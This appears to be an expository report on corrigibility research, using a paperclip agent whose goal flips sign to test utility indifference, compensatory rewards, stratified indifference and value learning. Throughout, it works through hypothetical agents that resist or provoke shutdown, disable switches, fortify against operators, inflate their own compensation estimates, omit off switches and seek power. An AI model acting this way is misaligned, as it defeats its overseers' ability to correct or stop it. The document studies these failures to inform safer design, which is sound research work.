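At the bar, the robot gets a reward of 1 for serving a drink to somebody with a wristband and −1 for serving somebody without one. The wristband sets the sign of the reward, as X does for clips. With only the door reward, the robot would give wristbands to people who looked old enough, and with only the bar reward, it would serve the people with wristbands. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that a robot with both rewards gives everybody a wristband.

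By their numbers, a visitor who looks too young has a two in three chance of being too young, so giving that person a wristband carries an expected penalty of less than 0.007. The robot has an incentive to do it because it can then almost certainly sell a drink for a reward of 1.

Manipulation can still be possible when an event is unriggable. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that is about to play chess. If a coin lands heads, the agent plays white and earns 1 if white wins. If it lands tails, the agent plays black and earns 1 if white doesn't win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the colours. Each function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent makes the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

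One reward function in this example is 1 minus the other, so swapping them flips the sign. An agent equally likely to become a paperclip maximiser or minimiser would have the same incentive if the event that set the sign, such as a solar storm, also cut the power. It would prefer to be a minimiser during the storm, when its factory can't run, and a maximiser in calm weather.

Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stricter condition. A process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so that the agent's actions can reveal those facts but never change which function is correct. An astronomical event meets this condition as long as the utility function refers to the event itself. But if the designers define X as whatever the telescope's output file contains, the agent can change X by editing the file.

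### Why operators can't use it to decide later

If operators define X = 0 to mean that they have pressed a button, the agent again has reason to stop them, even if its chance of success is tiny, because each clip counts 199 until they press it. If they instead kept X tied to the astronomical event and tried to overwrite u# by hand, the agent would resist as usual, because replacing u# with −u on day 1 would cut its expected score from 716.4 to 0.

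Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the problem of timing with an envelope. If the designers tell an agent to maximise the reward that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago, the agent can't influence what was written. If the reward is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own. If the reward is what somebody would have written in an hour's time had the agent never been turned on, the agent again has no influence.

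For a sign flip, the operators could write "plus" or "minus" in the envelope before they start the agent, and open it at the end of day 5. But they would have to choose the sign before the agent has done anything. Using the sign they would have written if nobody had turned the agent on doesn't help either. If the agent is flooding the warehouse on day 3, the operators in that imagined case never see the flood. Armstrong and O'Rourke concede that a design of this kind doesn't give people actual control over the agent. Armstrong and colleagues go further and conclude that a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

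Armstrong and O'Rourke offer a partial way round this, called a causal counterfactual. In the concert example, the robot's reward for drinks counts only the visitors whom a human picks for a check. The robot earns 1 for serving a checked visitor with valid identification and −1 for serving a checked visitor without it. It can't affect whom the humans pick or how old anybody is, and giving out extra wristbands doesn't raise its reward for drinks. It therefore gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are old enough. To use this method for a sign flip, operators would have to arrange in advance two random events that the agent can't influence, one to stand in for each of their possible decisions.

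### An even chance of either sign

Now remove the multipliers and suppose that clips count as bad with probability p and as good with probability 1 − p. A permanent clip is then worth

(1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p.

The same weight applies to anything the agent fixes in advance. A clip that the agent can destroy if it turns out to be a minimiser is worth more, 1 − p, because the clip never lowers the agent's utility.

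| Probability p that clips turn out to be bad | Value of a permanent clip | Value of a clip the agent can destroy later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | −0.98 | 0.01 |

Even in the last row, the agent would build the factory and make clips if it were sure it could destroy them all in time. Armstrong's multiplier is needed only for clips that may outlast the observation.

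Armstrong described what he called a resource-gathering agent, whose utility is u if some future observation goes one way and −u if it goes the other, each with a 50% chance (p = 0.5). He argued that the agent would be indifferent for now between creating and destroying clips, because the expected gain under u cancels the expected loss under −u, but would still collect resources to use once it learned which utility it had. This indifference holds only for changes that the agent can't reverse. A permanent clip has an expected value of zero, but one that the agent can melt later has an expected value of half a point and is itself a small resource.

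With an even chance, the agent's expected score is

½(u₁ − u₀),

which is half the gap between the clips it would end with as a maximiser and the clips it would end with as a minimiser. It has no preference about the number of clips as such, and tries only to widen the gap. The earlier u# agent has the same motive alongside its interest in clips, because 1.99u₁ − 0.99u₀ can also be written as u₁ + 0.99(u₁ − u₀). The factor Ω enlarges the first term and leaves the second as it is.

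Suppose other people own plenty of clips, so the agent could either raise or lower the total. A machine that could make 250 extra clips after the observation is worth 125 to the agent, and so is a machine that could destroy 250 extra clips. Enough money to buy either machine is worth 250, because the agent can wait until it knows which one it needs. The agent therefore saves money and avoids committing to one kind of machine. An agent that foresees its utility function being replaced would instead spend the money before the switch.

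Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define an agent's power in a similar way. For each reward function R that the agent might have, they take the most it could earn from a state s, written V(s), and subtract the reward for being in s to begin with. They then average over the reward functions and rescale for the discount factor γ:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

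If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can choose between two places to stay has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers. Power therefore measures how well an agent could do on average across many goals. Armstrong's agent would pursue a quantity of this kind directly, because it doesn't yet know its own goal.

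### The committee president

Armstrong saw that his agent was not a pure gatherer of resources, because its behaviour still depends on u. If a committee decided how many paperclips there should be in the world, the agent would try desperately to become its president, since the president could raise or lower the number. It would have little interest in running the equivalent committee for staples.

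He repairs this by giving the agent a probability distribution P over many different utility functions, with P(v) = P(−v) for each function v. A later event outside the agent's control determines which one it uses. Until then, each function cancels its own negative, so the agent has no preference about clips, staples or anything else already fixed. It still values resources that would help with many possible goals.

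To illustrate the effect on the committee with invented numbers, suppose the presidency would let the agent raise or lower the number of clips by 5,000, while a sum of money would let it raise or lower the number of whichever good turned out to matter by 250. If only clips can matter, the presidency is worth 5,000 and the money 250, so the agent campaigns for the post. If each of 100 goods is equally likely to be the one that matters, the presidency is worth 50 and the money is still worth 250.

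This works only if P covers substantially different goals. A distribution over many slight variations on u would be almost the same as u alone. Which variations are slight is also hard to say, because u and 10u lead to the same choices but have different weights in an average. P must therefore range over functions with definite scales. Armstrong suggested giving simpler functions a higher probability. A commenter on an earlier version of the idea objected that an agent can't be completely ignorant of its future utility. It must have some probabilities, and its actions will depend on them.

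Later formal work supports the commenter. Turner and colleagues note that their measure of power depends on the choice of distribution, so even a dead end has the greatest possible power if the agent is certain to value being there. Tarsney compares positions by the lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) that an agent could bring about from each. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to pick it. But most choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no such ranking of power covers every pair of options. The presidency and the money are such a pair, so which counts as more power depends on P.

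Armstrong mainly wanted to use the resource-gathering agent to measure how much power other agents accumulate, and as a model of behaviour to avoid. He also considered designing an agent that pursues its own goals while limiting how well it would do as a pure resource gatherer. He used the symmetric probabilities to make it harder to exploit an agent that accepts value changes.

Most designers want an agent that does something useful before it has learned its goal. In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) point out that nobody would be happy with a household robot that wouldn't bake a cake until it had learned how its owners wanted their walls painted. Their agent is unsure of its reward function. It earns what reward it can, but is penalised for any action that makes one of the possible reward functions harder to satisfy later. To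 calculate the penalty, they measure how much the action reduces the best attainable result for each function, compared with doing nothing. They ignore improvements, average the losses weighted by probability, and multiply the average by a number λ.

In the ten-day example with an even chance of either sign, sealing 40 clips in the vault reduces what a future minimiser can achieve by 40 clips. If we ignore the day spent sealing them, it doesn't reduce what a future maximiser can achieve, so the average loss is 20 and the penalty is 20λ. Raising λ makes the agent more reluctant to seal the vault, and raising Ω in Armstrong's formula makes it less reluctant. The penalty applies only when the agent chooses an action, so the agent can begin a plan that would eventually close off an option, then stop to learn more about its goal before the step that closes it off.

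## Compensating the agent for the switch

An agent that foresees the replacement of its utility function resists because it expects to lose by the change, at least 320 clips in the ten-day example. Designers, who write the agent's utility function, could remove this motive by adding a number, called the compensatory reward, to its score at the moment of the switch. This makes up for the loss without producing more clips, which would defeat the purpose of the flip. If the reward exactly offsets the expected loss, the agent has no reason to prevent the switch or to bring it about.

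### Making two outcomes equal

The idea began with the AI and the detonator. In his 2010 report, Armstrong wanted the AI not to care whether the explosives went off, so that it would have no reason to seize the detonator before misbehaving. Let X be a random event, such as a quantum measurement, that sets off the explosives if X = 1. For each history up to that moment, the designers take the agent's expected utility if X = 1 and if X = 0. They leave u as it is in worlds where X = 0, and in the other worlds they replace it with

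u − (expected u if X = 1) + (expected u if X = 0).

The average over the worlds with X = 1 then equals the average over the worlds with X = 0. Armstrong proves that the probability of X no longer affects any decision the agent makes before X. The designers don't need to understand what u rewards or what would count as misbehaviour, as long as they can edit u.

The compensation depends on what the agent has done so far. Suppose the explosives would destroy the agent at the end of day 5 but leave its clips intact (the ten-day figures in this section are worked out from the published formulas). If the agent has built the factory, it has 60 clips. It would end with 60 after an explosion and 360 without one, so the formula adds 300 to the utility of worlds with the explosion. If it has worked by hand, it has 50 clips and could reach 110 by building the factory late, so the formula adds 60.

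*Corrigibility* (Soares et al., 2015), which Armstrong co-wrote, uses the example of a shutdown button to show why a fixed bonus doesn't work. If the bonus for being shut down is too low, the agent gains by keeping people away from the button. If it is too high, the agent gains by getting them to press it, perhaps by deliberately doing harm to alarm them. Even a bonus that was right at first becomes too low or too high when the agent's prospects change.

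Under the factory plan, a fixed bonus of 360 would make the agent indifferent to the sign flip. But if the agent received a second factory just before the switch, it could make 660 clips by staying a maximiser, so it would resist the flip despite the bonus. If instead a fire destroyed the factory and the clips, staying a maximiser would be worth only 60, and the agent would welcome the flip.

### The rule for a change of goal

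*Proper value learning through indifference* extends the method from events to changes of utility function. It begins with a donor who gives £10 a day to one charity and values a pound given to a second charity a tenth as much. If someone else gives £9 to the first charity, the donor loses nothing by sending the £10 to the second. By the same reasoning, Gandhi should agree to become a mass murderer if he is compensated for the difference, by his present values, between what he would do unchanged and what he would do as a murderer.

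For an agent that changes from u to v, the rule is

before the switch: U = u
after the switch: U = v + E(u | u→u) − E(v | u→v)

Here u→u is the event that the goal stays the same, and u→v is the event that it changes. In a sign flip, v is −u. Subtracting the expected value of −u is the same as adding the expected value of u, so after the flip

U = −u + E(u | u→u) + E(u | u→−u)

- −u is the part the agent can still influence, and it makes the agent a minimiser.
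- E(u | u→u) is the number of clips the agent could expect if it remained a maximiser, given everything it has done up to the switch.
- E(u | u→−u) is the number of clips it expects to be left once it has become a minimiser. It cancels the first term on average, so the agent is not penalised in advance for clips its later self fails to destroy.

The last two terms become constant at the switch, so they no longer affect the agent's choices. From then on, it destroys clips like any other minimiser.

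If the flip is certain, E(u | u→u) is conditioned on an event with probability zero, so calculating it means dividing zero by zero. Armstrong warned of this problem in 2010. The later post avoids it by having a random process carry out the change, with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of leaving the old goal in place.

Let M be the number of clips the agent would end with as a maximiser, and S the number that survive if it flips. The agent's expected score after the flip is −S + M + S = M, the same as if nothing changes. Before the switch, it therefore ranks its plans by M alone. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong describes the result as an agent that purely maximises the old function before the transition and the new one afterwards.

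### Why the first version charged twice

Armstrong's first version of the rule subtracted the expected value of the old function after the change, E(u | u→v), instead of the expected value of the new one. This follows directly from the story about the donor, since it pays the agent the difference between the two futures as measured by its old values. For a sign flip, it gives

U = −u + E(u | u→u) − E(u | u→−u)

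with an expected score of M − 2S. Each surviving clip costs the agent one point through −u and another through the compensation that was meant to make up for −u.

Suppose 100 clips are already in a vault that nobody can open. If the agent builds its factory and accepts the flip, M is 460 and S is 100, so it scores 260. If it spends day 1 trying to disable the switch, it scores 400 if it succeeds and 200 if it fails. It would make the attempt if its chance of success were above 0.3. Under the corrected rule, accepting the flip scores 460 and the attempt scores 400 whether or not it succeeds, so the agent doesn't try to disable the switch.

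The faulty rule also distorts what the agent makes before the switch. If the factory could make only indestructible clips, running it on day 5 would score 360 − 120 = 240, while leaving it idle that day would score 300. An agent meant to maximise paperclips would therefore choose not to run its finished factory that day.

Armstrong found the error with a milder change, from a function v to v − 10. The two functions lead to the same behaviour, so the first version gave no compensation and the agent lost 10 points. It would therefore have resisted a change that made no difference to its behaviour. With v + 10, it would have sacrificed up to 10 points to bring the change about. The sign flip shows more of the error, because the penalty then varies with the number of clips the agent leaves behind.

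The first version is the right payment for something else. In the general form given by Armstrong (2017), in *Indifference and compensatory rewards*, an agent with reward R₀ and policy π₀ that changes to R₁ and π₁ should receive

V(R₀ | π₀) − V(R₁ | π₁)

where V is the agent's own estimate of the reward it will get. Suppose the operators left u in place but forced the agent to destroy clips. Both rewards would be u, and the payment would be M − S. The agent would still count the S surviving clips as good, so its total would be M. The first version compensated an agent for being made to act against its values, when its values were what was going to change.

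### The ten-day example under the corrected rule

| Plan up to the end of day 5 | Clips on day 10 if the goal stays (M) | Clips on day 10 after the flip (S) | Compensation (M + S) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the factory and make 60 loose clips | 360 | 0 | 360 | 360 |
| Try to disable the switch, fail, and build the factory | 300 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Make 50 loose clips by hand | 110 | 0 | 110 | 110 |
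| Make 40 clips by hand and seal them in the vault | 100 | 40 | 140 | 100 |

The agent builds the factory, makes 60 clips on day 5, accepts the flip, and destroys all the clips by the end of day 7. An uncompensated agent that foresaw the same flip would have sealed 40 clips or tampered with the switch. The compensated agent gains nothing by doing either, because the day's work would lower M and the rule depends only on M.

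*Proper value learning through indifference* gives the general case. An agent can raise its present utility by a now, or wait and raise it by b later, when it will have a different goal. It acts now if a is larger and waits if b is larger. If it waits, it gets neither gain, because by then it no longer has the goal it was waiting to serve. In the ten-day example, most of the factory's 360 clips were due after the switch and are never made. Measured by u, the agent gives up 40 safe clips and gets none in return.

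The agent also does not try to make its later utility function easier to satisfy. An action that changes only what the later function can achieve also changes the term that the rule subtracts, so the two effects cancel. For the same reason, the agent has no preference between two possible new goals and gains nothing by manipulating its programmers into choosing an easy one. The hedonistic agent would prefer the easy goal, because it scores the future by the function it will have then.

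The compensated agent leaves its clips unprotected because protecting them would take time away from making more, not because it wants the minimiser to succeed. If sealing the vault took no time, the agent would be indifferent between sealing it and leaving it open.

### Bets against its own change

The compensated agent makes the same choices as an agent that doesn't know it will flip. A commenter on *Proper value learning through indifference* argued that compensation therefore amounts to giving the agent a false belief that the change almost certainly won't happen. Armstrong replied that the agent has no false beliefs, because it knows the change is coming but can't gain from knowing this. The commenter answered that nobody had produced a case in which the two designs act differently.

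The commenter seems to be right about the agent's choices, and Soares and colleagues prove a version of the claim. Before anyone presses the button, their compensated agent acts exactly like an ordinary agent that believes nobody will. The two agents differ in what they can tell their operators. On day 3, the agent with the false belief would forecast 360 clips for day 10, while the compensated agent would forecast none and keep building the factory.

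An agent that forecasts accurately can still accept bad bets. In Armstrong's example, an outsider asks the agent for £1,000,000 and promises to pay back three times as much the next day if the agent's goal is still the same. The agent knows that its goal will have changed by then, but it accepts because an agent whose goal was going to last would accept. Armstrong and O'Rourke explain this with a coin. Somebody who thinks the coin can't land heads will bet against heads at any odds. So will somebody whose payoff is fixed if it lands heads, since the bet makes no difference to them in that case. Compensation has the same effect because it fixes the agent's score after the switch at whatever it would have been without the switch.

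A dealer could exploit the agent without mentioning a bet. On day 5, the agent has no use for its furnace for melting clips, so the dealer trades it a cheap stamping press for the furnace. On day 6, the agent, now a minimiser, needs the furnace and has no use for the press, so the dealer reverses the trade and charges extra.

Armstrong's remedy is what he calls a pre-corriged agent. It has the utility function

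u + C Σ Q(v) v, where Q(v) = (P(v) + P(−v))/2.

P(v) is the probability that the agent's next goal will be v, and C sets the weight of the second term. Because Q gives v and −v equal weight, the second term rewards only the ability to pursue whichever goal applies, as with the resource-gathering agent. The agent should therefore be less willing to sell what its later self will need.

Armstrong acknowledges that Q can differ from P. His worst case is a goal that has no chance of being adopted but gets a weight of one half. A sign flip that is sure to happen is such a case. P(−u) is 1 and P(u) is 0, but Q gives each 0.5, so half of the agent's concern for its future goes to a u-maximiser that will never exist.

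Suppose a sum of money could produce 100 extra clips for a maximiser or destroy 100 extra clips for a minimiser, and the outsider offers to return k times the sum if the agent doesn't flip. Take the second term as half the gap between what the two later selves could achieve. Then the two options are worth

keep the money: 100 + 100C
take the bet: 100k + 50kC

The agent takes the bet if k is greater than (1 + C)/(1 + C/2). With C = 0, it accepts anything that returns more than its stake. With C = 1, the outsider has to offer more than about 1.33 times the stake, and with C = 10, more than about 1.83 times. The threshold stays below 2, however large C is. The outsider in Armstrong's example offers to triple the money, so the pre-corriged agent still hands over its £1,000,000.

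Designers can't solve this by using P in place of Q, because a permanent clip would then be worth 1 − C to the agent before the switch, and the agent would no longer be a plain u-maximiser. Armstrong thinks the mismatch may matter little in practice. He compares the agent to an investor who has no personal interest in certain stocks but would be foolish to trade them at prices far from everyone else's. Market prices would protect the agent if many outsiders competed to sell it a promise that will never cost them anything, since they would undercut one another until the agent paid almost nothing. But if the agent faces a single outsider who knows the date of the flip, it has no market price to consult.

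### Nobody maintains the switch

Operators might accept some bad bets from the agent if it doesn't resist the switch. But they also need the switch to work, and compensation gives the agent no reason to keep it working.

Soares and colleagues set out the problem in a model with three steps. The agent acts, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. Its utility is U_N if they don't press and U_S + f if they do, where f is the compensation, calculated from the first action:

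f = E(U_N | not pressed) − E(U_S | pressed)

The agent then shuts down when someone presses the button, and it won't give up anything just to make a press more or less likely. But suppose one first action is better than another by a tiny amount ε if nobody presses the button, and worse by a huge amount δ if somebody does. The paper proves that the agent chooses that action no matter how small ε is or how large δ is, because the worse things go after a press, the more compensation the agent expects.

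Their example is an agent that writes software for heavy machinery on a building site. The agent won't make the software stop the machines when somebody presses the button if writing it that way takes even slightly longer.

The paperclip agent would treat its factory in the same way. Suppose fitting the factory with an off switch would reduce production by one clip, and without one nobody could ever stop the machines. The agent leaves the off switch out, because before the flip it scores the plan without one at 360 and the plan with one at 359. After the flip, the factory makes 60 clips a day while the minimiser destroys 50, so 110 clips exist on day 10, whereas with an off switch there would be none.

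Arbital's entry on Armstrong's 2010 proposal traces the fault to the minus sign in the compensation, and advises "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function". The entry argues that if the agent takes future compensation into account, it acts as if the second utility function didn't exist, and so has no reason to keep a shutdown function when it rewrites itself. If it doesn't, it will disapprove of later versions of itself that calculate a different amount of compensation. Armstrong also warned in 2010 that a self-improving AI might not preserve its indifference.

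Soares and colleagues say that Armstrong's own version avoids this failure but still leads to bad gambles, and they leave the argument to his paper. In the ten-day example, the corrected rule does not avoid the failure, since the agent ranks plans by M and the off switch lowers M by one. The problem is hard to fix because the designers asked for an agent that acts exactly like a u-maximiser before the switch, and such an agent can't give up a single clip to help a later minimiser. Soares and colleagues find the same tension between two of their own requirements, and ask how much time and effort an agent ought to spend on keeping itself correctable.

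A related worry, raised in the comments on the 2014 post, is that an indifferent agent won't protect itself from a saboteur or an accident, and might even overwrite its utility function to free some memory. Armstrong answered that the agent is compensated only for changes made in a way its designers have specified, such as through a certain kind of conversation with certain people, and that it would resist any other change as an ordinary maximiser does. This deals with accidents, but it doesn't help if an impostor uses the approved channel or the people in charge of it are corrupt. The agent would then accept a switch from maximising human welfare to minimising it as readily as it would accept the same switch for paperclips.

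### Inflating the estimates

The agent calculates its own compensation, so it can cheat. *Double Corrigibility* points out that an agent expecting a change from u to v would gain by changing how it estimates, so that it overestimates what it would have achieved under u and underestimates what it will achieve under v. The agent will need the same estimates to make later decisions, which limits how far it can distort them.

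With a sign flip, the agent can inflate its compensation, E(u | u→u) + E(u | u→−u), with a single distortion, because overestimating the number of clips raises both terms. If it adds 1,000 to every estimate, the compensation for the factory plan rises from 360 to 1,360 + 1,000 = 2,360, although no more clips exist. The limit doesn't prevent this either, because the same error in every estimate leaves the ranking of plans unchanged.

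*Double Corrigibility* proposes a second layer of compensation. Let ρ be the agent's present method of estimating, ρ′ the one it might adopt, and C now the total of all its compensatory rewards. Whenever the agent changes its method, it receives

E_ρ(C | ρ→ρ) − E_ρ(C | ρ→ρ′)

Both terms use the old method. In the example, the agent receives 360 − 2,360 = −2,000, which wipes out the gain.

Armstrong later replaced this version because it also cancels the benefit of real improvements. If a more accurate method would let the agent run its factory at 70 clips a day, M would rise from 360 to 420, and the second layer would take away the extra 60. The newer rule lets the agent adopt the better method but uses the old one to calculate the compensation. The old method also gives an estimate of 420 clips for the faster factory, so that gain counts, but it doesn't give the invented 1,000. Armstrong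 also shows that designers don't need the second layer if, by each method's own calculation, its successors' estimates will match its own on average.

A researcher who had helped to introduce the word "corrigibility" to the field objected to the post's title. The researcher said that the word refers to the broad problem of building systems that reason without incentives to deceive or manipulate people, and that utility indifference is only one attempt at solving it.

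### When the attempt fails

Everything so far depends on E(u | u→u), the expected number of clips if the agent's goal doesn't change. A goal can stay the same in more than one way, and the agent's behaviour depends on which one the designers mean.

In the model by Soares and colleagues, the compensation equals the score the agent expects given that nobody presses the button. This lets the agent "manage the news". Suppose it gets 10 points if a fair coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The expected score given no press is then 10, so the agent gets 10 in compensation after tails as well. An agent that couldn't reach the button might commit itself to doing something destructive after every piece of bad luck, so that people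 would press it.

Armstrong's random process removes this incentive. After somebody presses the button, the change goes ahead unless the 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ event occurs. That event is independent of the coin, so the arm doesn't raise the agent's expected score.

But Armstrong (2017) points out in *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* that compensation makes the agent indifferent between a successful change and a failed attempt. The agent plans for the odd world that would follow a failed attempt, in which people would try again, try to shut the agent down, and panic at an event that should never have happened.

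In the ten-day example, suppose the operators would cut the power straight after a failed flip. The factory would stop, and the agent would end with the 60 clips from day 5. If it spent day 5 fortifying the factory against the operators, it would make no clips that day but could make 300 afterwards. The agent was designed not to resist, but it fortifies the factory because its compensation depends on how a fight after a failed flip would go. The flip then succeeds, as it almost certainly will, and the operators find the defences.

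Designers want the agent to be indifferent between people choosing u and people choosing v. A direct attempt at this brings back the trick with the coin. In Armstrong's example, people are equally likely to choose either function. The agent has a lottery ticket with a 1 in 10 chance of winning, and the prize would let it raise whichever function they choose to 1. If the ticket loses, u is worth 0 and v is worth 0.5. The agent arranges for people to choose u only if the ticket wins, so u is certain to be worth 1 if they choose it. If compensation raises v to match, the agent is guaranteed a score of 1 even though the ticket will probably lose.

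His proposed solution, stratified indifference, sorts possible worlds by the utility function people would have chosen if the agent had taken some default action, such as doing nothing. The agent then evaluates each world with that function, even if its actual behaviour changes people's minds. The lottery trick now scores 0.3, while leaving people alone scores 0.325.

For a sign flip, the value of an action a becomes

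P(plus by default) × E(u | a) − P(minus by default) × E(u | a)

with each expectation taken over its own group of worlds. If the operators will flip the sign whatever the agent does, the first weight is 0 and the second is 1, so the agent is a minimiser from day 1 and never makes a clip. Stratified indifference treats the operators' choice as a discovery about which function was right all along. It may suit an agent that is learning its values, but it can't produce one that maximises until Friday and minimises afterwards.

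It also ignores corrections that the agent's own conduct provokes. One commenter observed that people would hardly ever shut down an AI that did nothing, so the default probability of shutdown is close to zero, and the agent would sometimes disregard the signal. Armstrong agreed that the agent would reason this way. He added that it wants only to learn what people would have chosen and has no particular desire to preserve the mechanism by which they choose.

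### The price of a seamless transition

Armstrong and O'Rourke treat a change of goal as one of three things that indifference methods can achieve. The others are rewards that depend on an event the agent doesn't try to influence, and agents that act as if an event could never happen. They call the change of goal a seamless transition, and pay for it with a single corrective reward just after the switch:

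(best expected value of the old reward) − (expected value of the new reward under the agent's own policy)

The agent's choices are provably the best ones for the old reward until the switch and for the new reward afterwards.

The method is most useful in their example of the concert robot, which gave everybody a wristband when its two rewards were added together. If the robot instead switches from the door reward to the bar reward after handing out the wristbands, the correction cancels whatever it would gain from the extra ones. So it gives wristbands only to visitors who look old enough, and later serves anyone wearing one. The designers want the robot to ignore its later goal in this case.

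Some learning agents need no correction when people interrupt them. Q-learning rates an action by the best action available next, even if somebody forces the agent to take a different one, so interruptions don't change its estimates. Sarsa, a related method, uses the action the agent actually takes next, so it needs a corrective reward to keep interruptions from affecting what it learns. According to Arbital's entry, however, Q-learning is easy to interrupt only because it can't represent interruptions, a limitation that a more general intelligence probably wouldn't share. Interruptions change only the agent's behaviour, so neither result covers a sign flip.

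Armstrong and O'Rourke also admit that the corrective reward is unstable, because an agent that deleted it would neither gain nor lose expected reward and so has no incentive to keep it. They suggest subtracting only 1 − ε times the value of the new reward, for some small ε. They expect this to make the correction more stable, with the agent probably still behaving as intended.

After a sign flip, the adjusted score is M − εS, so each surviving clip lowers the score by ε. With ε = 0.01, the agent now gives up one clip to have an off switch in the factory, which lets its later self stop the machines. The score is 360 − 1.1 = 358.9 without the switch, because 110 clips survive, and 359 with it, because none do.

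The same ε also gives the agent a reason to resist the switch. If 100 clips lay in a vault that nobody could open, the switch would lower the agent's score by one point, and it would give up as much as one clip to prevent it. Writing the new function as 1,000 − u instead of −u would reverse the motive. The minimiser would behave identically, but under the factory plan the leftover would be worth 10 points, and the agent would give up as many as 10 clips to ensure the switch. Raising ε strengthens the agent's motive to help its later self and its motive to prevent or ensure the switch in the same proportion.

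## What the sign flip shows about value-change proposals

Designers of a value-change proposal want to know whether an agent will let them replace its goal, and a sign flip is an easy way to test this. Any plan that raises u lowers minus u, so the agent's preparations are easy to interpret. Sealing clips in a vault serves the old goal, while building a furnace to melt them serves the new one.

### Questions for a proposal

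Suppose the designers tell the agent in the ten-day example that its sign will certainly flip at the end of day 5. They can then ask:

- Does the agent resist, by giving up clips to prevent or postpone the flip?
- Does it seek the flip, by giving up clips to bring it about?
- Can the agent profit by exploiting the terms of the change, or can an outsider exploit the agent?
- Does it prepare, for example by building a vault or a furnace?
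- What does it leave behind, such as sealed clips, copies of itself or machines that nobody can stop?
- Once it is a minimiser, would it accept a second flip, back to u?

The test is worth running twice, once with −u as the new function and once with 1,000 − u. Both produce the same minimiser, so a sound design should give the same results each time.

The last question matters because an agent can accept one flip and then defend its new goal. Suppose the operators plan to turn the minimiser back into a maximiser at the end of day 7, and the agent can wreck its factory in a day. If a minimiser with 60 loose clips foresees this and can't switch itself off, it should melt 50 clips on day 6 and wreck the factory on day 7. Only 40 clips will exist on day 10, the 10 it had no time to melt and 30 that it makes by hand after becoming a maximiser again. If it instead melted all 60 and left the factory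 standing, there would be 180.

Compensation avoids this problem. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) applies the same rule to a sequence of utility functions and carries the constants from each change over to the next. At every stage, the agent picks the act that is best by its current function, assuming the next change will fail. The minimiser therefore melts its clips but has no reason to wreck the factory.

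### Cake or death

Value learning treats a change of goal as a discovery. The agent is unsure which utility function is correct, and it revises its probabilities as people tell it more. Armstrong uses an example based on a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard to show how this can go wrong. An agent can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It thinks cakes and deaths are equally likely to be what it should value, and it can ask which is right before it acts.

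In the naive version of the problem, the agent uses its present half-and-half values to judge what it will do after hearing the answer. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which it values at half a point each, for a score of 1.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to bake one cake, worth 0.5, or cause three deaths, worth 1.5, so its expected score is 1. It therefore doesn't ask. The realistic agent also judges its later acts by its present values, so it refuses to change its own goal.

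Armstrong corrects this by scoring each possible world with the function that is correct in that world. Asking then has an expected score of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 (this report's calculation), and not asking still has 1.5, so the agent asks.

This correction doesn't help if the agent can predict the answer. Suppose it can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it predicts that people will tell it to value cake. If it asks, it will bake the cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, its values will stay split evenly between cake and death, and it will score 1.5 by causing three deaths, so it prefers not to ask. If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death, it would give up some utility to hear the same answer. Armstrong calls this the sophisticated Cake or Death problem.

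To rule it out, he requires that no action can shift the agent's probabilities in a direction it can predict. If P(u) is its present probability that u is correct, then for every action a,

E(later P(u) given a) = P(u)

He calls this "conservation of expected ethics". It resembles the rule that someone who expects evidence to make them more confident tomorrow should already be more confident today. The agent can still learn a lot. An answer may move its probability for cake from 0.5 to 0 or 1, provided it considers both outcomes equally likely.

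An agent can meet this condition and still prefer not to learn what it should make. Suppose it can make three of one thing or one of the other, and will find out which is easier before it acts. It expects to score 1.5. If a reliable source is about to tell it that the right thing to make is the harder one, its expected score falls to 1, so it would rather not listen. The condition still holds because the agent's probability that cake is the right thing to make is still one half. Armstrong therefore requires the equality to hold given any fact, such as the fact that cake is easy. He doubts whether such a strong condition is useful in practice and doesn't know how to design an agent that meets it.

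### Why a scheduled flip is not learning

Suppose a value learner is certain on day 1 that clips are good, and also certain that it will consider them bad on day 6. Its expected later probability for −u is 1, so Armstrong's condition requires its present probability for −u to be 1 too. An agent that meets the condition therefore minimises from day 1 and never makes a clip. Like stratified indifference, value learning can't produce an agent that maximises until a date it knows about and minimises afterwards.

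If the designers dropped the condition, the agent would resist. Suppose it starts out certain of u but will accept an announcement at the end of day 5 as proof that −u is correct. If it hears the announcement, its best possible score is 0, with no clips left. If it spends day 1 trying to block the announcement and succeeds with probability q, its expected score is 300q. It loses nothing by failing, because its factory will still be empty when the announcement comes. So it would try if it had any chance of success, whereas a realistic agent with a vault would need a chance above 0.13.

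It would also fail the check with 1,000 − u. Hearing the announcement would then be worth 1,000 points, compared with 360 for remaining a maximiser, so the agent would try to hear it.

Operators can still surprise a value learner that meets the condition if they know something it doesn't. But the more likely it thinks a flip is, the less strongly it can favour maximising now. If it is 99% sure that clips are good, for example, it can't believe there is more than a 2% chance that it will later consider clips at least as likely to be bad as good. A higher chance would raise its expected later probability for −u above its present 1%.

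The same limit applies to a second flip. A minimiser that is 99% sure clips are bad can change back, but only if it sees evidence it thought unlikely to appear. If the first announcement left it completely certain, no later evidence would change its probabilities, so the operators would have to leave it with some doubt after each flip.

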